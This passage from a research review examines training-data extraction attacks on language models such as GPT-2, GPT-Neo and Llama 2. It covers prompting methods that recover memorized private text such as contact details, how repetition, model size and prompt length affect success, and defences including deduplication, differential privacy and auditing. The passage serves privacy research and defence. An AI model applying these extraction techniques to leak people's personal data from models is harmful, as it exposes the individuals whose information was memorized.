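Two studies from 2025 question whether extraction proves memorization. In one of them, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with GPT-2's architecture and collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete when given the first half. They found 151,598 such sequences for the model with 1.6 billion parameters. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

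Liu and colleagues then searched the original data for text similar to a random selection of these surviving sequences. Every one had near-duplicates that the exact filter had missed. When they instead deleted any passage that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1% of the sequences survived, and more of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They report no case of a model creatively reconstructing an unseen text. They mainly criticize defining training data by exact overlap.

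*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the removal experiment with OLMo-2-1B. Many of the sequences the model could complete were licences and other boilerplate, which often exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting one exact wording may leave plenty of others.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue more broadly that a model can produce a string without having stored it. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can answer a sum it never saw. They trained models on deduplicated web text and measured how often greedy decoding completed training sequences and unseen ones. With very small training sets, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the completion rate for training sequences fell until it almost equalled the rate for unseen text. They concluded that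 generalization explained all the remaining successful extractions.

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither study removed near-duplicates of training text from the sequences it treated as unseen. A model that completes a slightly altered copy of a famous quotation has probably memorized the quotation. They add that a negative result for one extraction method does not refute a properly calibrated result from another.

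The reply is persuasive for the 40% figure, and the search by Liu and colleagues supports it. The reply is less decisive against Morris and colleagues, who did compare training text with unseen text and found almost no difference. But they had taken unusual care to remove duplicates. Their result suggests that little text may be extractable verbatim from a model trained on a large enough set of unrepeated text. It does not rule out memorization in GPT-2, whose training documents contained many repeated strings.

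### How strong the evidence is for GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues did not run a matched comparison. To do so, they could have searched for the same 1,800 candidates in a similar collection of web pages from after GPT-2's cutoff, with any older text removed, and counted the matches.

The OLMo floors cannot replace that control. OLMo 2 32B has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and is probably much better at predicting unseen text, which suggests fewer accidental matches for GPT-2. But the GPT-2 candidates were selected partly for being easy to predict, and they could match any page in the dataset instead of one particular ending, which suggests more.

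The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the kind of text, and it is weakest for sequences that follow a rule. Nearly ten samples contain whole numbers counting up from some value, and others contain Fibonacci numbers. A model could continue these without having seen that particular run, and Carlini and colleagues did not find them surprising. A language model is unlikely to calculate the digits of π, so it probably memorized them, but they appear on so many pages that memorizing them reveals nothing private.

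Long verbatim passages from licences and religious texts are good evidence of memorization because their exact wording is hard to predict, but so many pages contain these texts that they are poor evidence that GPT-2 memorized any particular document.

Many of the more distinctive news samples are lists of headlines from the website The Hill that share an odd template, including two words run together at the start. One of these merged words apparently occurs nowhere else on the web, so a model would not produce it from general knowledge of the news.

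The UUID is far stronger evidence. It is of a type that contains 122 random bits. Suppose that GPT-2 had invented a million such identifiers and that its training set contained another million. The expected number of accidental matches would be about

$$\frac{10^6\times10^6}{2^{122}}\approx2\times10^{-25}.$$

For strings with 50 random bits, the same calculation gives about 0.001 accidental matches, but it gives far more for shorter strings. One of the nine strings found in a single document has only ten characters and starts with "0x", the usual prefix for a hexadecimal number. The other eight characters can hold at most 32 bits, for which the calculation gives more than 200 accidental matches, so that string would need support from the text around it.

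In the block of contact details, GPT-2 produced a phone number, fax number, email address and work address that all belonged to the person it had named. It might produce one valid phone number by chance, but a full set of matching details suggests memorization.

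## How model size, repetition and prompts affect memorization

The 604 confirmed samples show that GPT-2 XL had memorized some of its training text, but not how often a string had to occur before the model memorized it, or whether a smaller model would have memorized it too. Earlier studies had planted artificial sentences in a training set at different frequencies, but planted sentences may not be memorized in the same way as real ones. Carlini and colleagues found a natural version of this experiment in GPT-2's training data.

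### The Reddit links

The experiment used one page from Pastebin, a site where people post plain text. Someone had compiled the page to tag Reddit users who posted often on certain topics. It repeated many links because many of these users had commented on the same posts. The links had the same format (a shared opening, a six-character code for the post, and the post's title), but one occurred 8 times and another 359 times. OpenAI confirmed that the counts were accurate to within 5%.

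Carlini et al. gave the shared opening to GPT-2 XL, Medium and Small and drew 10,000 continuations from each model with top-n sampling. A link counted only if a continuation matched it exactly. An exact match is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. If the codes consist of digits and lower-case letters, there are about 2.2 billion possible codes, and 10,000 random guesses would have roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of including a particular code.

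For links that a model did not produce, the researchers tried an easier test. They added the six-character code to the prompt, so the model had to supply only the title, and they used beam search.

| Occurrences on the page | Exposures in 12 epochs | XL | Medium | Small |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 359 | 4,308 | yes | yes | with help |
| 113 | 1,356 | yes | yes | no |
| 76 | 912 | yes | with help | no |
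| 72 | 864 | yes | no | no |
| 64 | 768 | yes | yes | no |
| 56 | 672 | yes | yes | no |
| 51 (two links) | 612 | yes | with help | no |
| 35 | 420 | yes | with help | no |
| 33 | 396 | yes | no | no |
| 17 (two links) | 204 | no | no | no |
| 8 | 96 | no | no | no |

XL produced every link that occurred 33 times or more. Medium produced four without help and four more with it. Small produced only the most frequent link, and only with help. All three models were trained on the same data with the same method, so the comparison is good evidence that size mattered. Repetition also mattered, but it was not the only factor. Medium produced links that occurred 56 and 64 times but could not produce one that occurred 72 times, even with help.

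The experiment was small. Carlini et al. wrote that XL memorized "over 18×" as much content as Small in one setting, but the printed table has only 13 links and is labelled a subset. In those rows, XL produced ten links and Small produced one, with help. Carlini, Lee and colleagues later reported in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that the full set had fewer than 30 links. With so few, the ratio could exceed 18 only if Small produced a single link, and a second would have halved it. The evidence that XL memorized more is convincing, but 18 is not a reliable measure of how much more.

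### What "one document" hides

Every link in the table counts as $k=1$, even though exposures during training ranged from about 100 to about 4,300 per link. XL succeeded with as few as 33 occurrences, which corresponds to about 400 exposures.

The same applies to the nine random-looking strings from single documents. Even the least frequent, with 10 occurrences, had about 120 exposures, and the median string, with 64, had about 770.

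XL reproduced the string with 120 exposures but failed on two links with about 200. This may be partly because the researchers found the strings and links differently. They took the random strings from text that GPT-2 had already produced, so the list contains only successes, and nobody knows how many other strings with ten occurrences the model failed to learn. The links came from a page chosen in advance, so their table includes failures. Thirty-three occurrences is therefore the lowest count at which the model succeeded in one small test, not a general threshold.

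Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured on a much larger scale how repetition affects memorization. They used EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and the Pile, the 825 GB public dataset on which EleutherAI had trained them. For each sequence length from 50 to 500 tokens, they took about 50,000 sequences, with 1,000 from each band of repetition counts. They gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced those 50 exactly. The share of sequences reproduced rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions. The models rarely reproduced sequences that occurred only a few times.

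The relationship between repetition and memorization was less regular in T5, a family of Google models that fill in missing words. T5 was more likely to complete sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times than sequences that occurred 159 to 196 times. The less frequent group consisted mostly of whitespace, which is easy to predict.

### How the prompt changes the result

Carlini et al. illustrated the effect of the prompt with the digits of π. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 XL produced the first 25 digits correctly under greedy decoding and 500 with a better search method. Given "pi is 3.14159", it produced 799 under greedy decoding, so adding two words helped more than improving the search. A prompt that first gave the opening digits of *e* raised this to 824.

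π is an unusually favourable case because so many web pages contain its digits, but the extracted samples were sensitive to their prompts too. Of the 273 memorized samples that came from web-text prompts, none could be reproduced reliably from its original prompt of 5 to 10 tokens. The first success had depended partly on which tokens the program happened to draw. When the researchers supplied all the text before the memorized passage, GPT-2 reproduced nearly all of them with high probability.

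Carlini, Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in the 6-billion-parameter model, which completed 33% of their test sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. An outsider will seldom have 450 tokens of the right document, so much of this text is hard to extract in practice. But a test with short prompts will also miss much of what a model has memorized.

### Model size after GPT-2

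Across the GPT-Neo models, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of sequences completed by 19 percentage points. To check whether larger models did better simply because they predict all text better, Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave the same sequences to GPT-2, which was trained on WebText, not the Pile. GPT-2 XL completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, and larger versions of GPT-2 did not show the growth seen in GPT-Neo. Most of the effect of size in GPT-Neo therefore came from memorization.

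The 19-point figure comes from a sample that deliberately included far more repeated text than the Pile does. In a random sample of 1,000-token sequences, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest model to 7% for the largest, which is less than two points per tenfold increase in size.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the original attack and applied it to GPT-2 again. They prompted each model with five-token pieces of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched for stretches of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. For models without a public training set, such as GPT-2, they searched nine terabytes of web text instead. Such stretches made up 0.135% of GPT-2's output and contained 165,628 distinct 50-token strings. Models of similar size gave very different results:

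| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of output | Distinct 50-token strings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RedPajama-INCITE | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| LLaMA | 7 | 0.294% | 627,719 |
| OPT | 6.7 | 0.094% | 108,787 |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 | 0.135% | 165,628 |
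| OPT | 1.3 | 0.031% | 38,941 |

GPT-2 XL produced more memorized strings than OPT and Falcon models that were more than four times its size. Within each family, though, the larger model produced more distinct strings than the smaller one. LLaMA 65B, for example, produced 4.7 times as many as LLaMA 7B.

Nasr and colleagues attribute part of the difference between model families to the length of training, since Meta trained LLaMA for an unusually long time and OPT for relatively few steps. Some of the difference may come from the search, which misses memorized text that isn't in the nine-terabyte collection. This probably does not explain Falcon's low figure, because the collection included a large part of Falcon's training data.

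More recent measurements also show a strong effect of size, but one that depends heavily on the text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 2 models on books from their training data. The table gives the share of overlapping passages in each book for which greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens from a 50-token prompt:

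| Book | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 0.47% | 0.79% | 7.24% |
| *Winnie the Pooh* | 0.10% | 0.29% | 3.75% |
| *Orlando* | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.11% |

None of the models completed any passage from a 2025 book that they could not have seen. On *Gatsby*, for each tenfold increase in size, the completion rate rose by about 1 percentage point between 7B and 13B and about 9 points between 13B and 70B, so the results do not follow the straight line found for GPT-Neo.

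The choice of book made a larger difference than model size. Llama 2 70B reproduced passages from *Gatsby* at about 66 times the rate for *Orlando* and 15 times the rate at which the 7B model reproduced *Gatsby*. The difference between the books is likely due to repetition in the training data. The two *Orlando* passages that the paper prints as examples of extraction are quotations from Joseph Addison and *Gulliver's Travels*, and these quotations presumably appear in many other places.

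The same paper found a steadier rise in two other model families. The rate rose from 0.25% at 7B to 0.61% at 32B for OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, and from 0.74% at 1B to 3.84% at 12B for Pythia on emails from the company Enron. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extended this research to commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models*.

### Why 604 is a minimum

Some papers use the 604 samples to calculate how much of its training data GPT-2 memorized. Carlini, Lee and colleagues give a lower bound of 0.00000015% of the dataset, and Nasr and colleagues say the attack recovered about 0.00001%. Both figures are too small to match the samples. WebText is 40 GB, so the percentages correspond to 60 bytes and 4,000 bytes. A typical block of contact details is longer than 60 bytes.

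A sample of 256 tokens is about 1 KB of text. If all 604 samples consisted entirely of memorized text and none overlapped, they would amount to

$$\frac{604\times10^3\ \text{bytes}}{40\times10^9\ \text{bytes}}\approx0.0015\%$$

of the training set. That is the most the samples themselves could contain, and 10,000 times the smaller published figure. The researchers also extended some samples into much longer passages, which this calculation leaves out.

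Even the corrected figure counts only the memorized text that the researchers found. The 165,628 strings from the later test suggest that there was more to find, but they are not directly comparable with the 604 samples. One memorized passage of 256 tokens contains 207 overlapping strings of 50 tokens, so about 800 such passages could account for all 165,628.

Generating far more text still misses many memorized sequences. Nasr and colleagues found 5,010 test sequences that the GPT-Neo family's 6-billion-parameter model completed when given the real preceding text. Only 1,799 of these also appeared in several hundred billion tokens generated from unrelated prompts. Another 618 appeared only in the generated text, so prompting with the real preceding text also missed some memorized sequences.

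Some memorized text is too improbable to appear in practice by sampling. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* found that, for books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, the minimum probability for a 50-token passage to count as memorized was as low as 10<sup>-27</sup>. At that probability, someone would have to generate about 10<sup>27</sup> continuations to expect one copy.

### Deduplication

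Carlini and colleagues proposed several defences, including more thorough deduplication, because OpenAI had removed duplicate documents but not repetition within them. All 359 copies of one Reddit link remained on a single page. The researchers suggested removing repeated passages within documents, or limiting how much any one source could contribute.

Later tests found that deduplicating the training data reduces memorization of moderately repeated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues had trained models of 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2 XL, on a web dataset with and without its repeated 50-token strings. Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested these models on sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data. The model trained on deduplicated data completed 1.2% of them, compared with 3.6% for the other model. Deduplication did not help with sequences that had occurred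 more than about 100 times, probably because the procedure missed slightly different copies. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel also reported a benefit in *Deduplicating training data mitigates privacy risks in language models* (2022).

In the Pythia models, however, deduplication did not reduce memorization. EleutherAI trained one set of these models on the Pile and another on a deduplicated version, and Nasr and colleagues found slightly more memorized text in the output of the second set. At 1.4 billion parameters, memorized text made up 0.578% of the output with deduplication and 0.453% without it. At 6.9 billion, the shares were 0.596% and 0.548%. The models trained on deduplicated data also produced 2–3% more distinct memorized strings.

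These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Carlini, Lee and colleagues tracked particular sequences whose copies deduplication was meant to remove. Nasr and colleagues counted any training text a model produced, including text whose near-duplicates had survived deduplication. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they removed only exact copies. Deduplication probably protects many individual strings, but the label "deduplicated" on a dataset is weak evidence that a model trained on it will leak less overall.

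### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can influence the finished model. In its simplest form, a training procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing a record hardly changes which model is likely to result. If each web page is one record, the guarantee covers the whole Pastebin page, however often a link occurs there. Document-level deduplication misses such repetition within a page.

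The guarantee weakens when several pages contain the same information. For six pages, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{6\varepsilon}$, which at $\varepsilon=1$ is an increase from about 2.7 to about 400. The contact details in the GPT-2 paper's main example appeared on six web pages, so protecting each page separately could leave the person with little protection. Protecting each person would require knowing which pages concern whom, and web data has no such labels.

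Carlini and colleagues also expected training with differential privacy to take longer and to make the model worse at learning rare facts. They noted that GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5 had all been trained without it. In 2022, Carlini, Lee and colleagues still described private training as expensive and harmful to model quality, and added that it does not prevent memorization of highly duplicated text.

### Filtering and auditing

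Developers can filter personal information out of the training data or avoid sites that are likely to contain it. Pastebin was the twelfth most common domain in GPT-2's training set, so excluding it would have removed some of the sensitive text that the attack recovered. Carlini and colleagues considered filtering useful but expected any filter to miss some private data.

A developer can also block memorized text as the model produces it, but a filter that looks only for exact copies would miss slightly altered ones. The 2026 *Gatsby* results include 1,289 passages for which Llama 2 70B had no chance of producing the exact 50-token ending under the sampling method used, but at least a 0.1% chance of producing a version within five token edits. The differences were often trivial, such as a space beside a dash.

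Carlini and colleagues recommended auditing finished models for memorized text, even after private training. An audit's result depends on its method. When *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk* tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of passages exactly. Counting near-verbatim endings with at least a 0.1% chance of being generated raised the figure to 2.57%. The gap between the two methods grew with model size, so an audit based on greedy decoding would understate memorization most for the largest models.

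Short or unrelated prompts miss much of what a model has memorized, so auditors need access to the training data, which outsiders usually don't have. Carlini, Lee and colleagues suggested that a provider could make extraction harder by limiting the length of users' prompts, at least until stronger attacks appeared. This would also make it harder for outside researchers to find out what the model had memorized.
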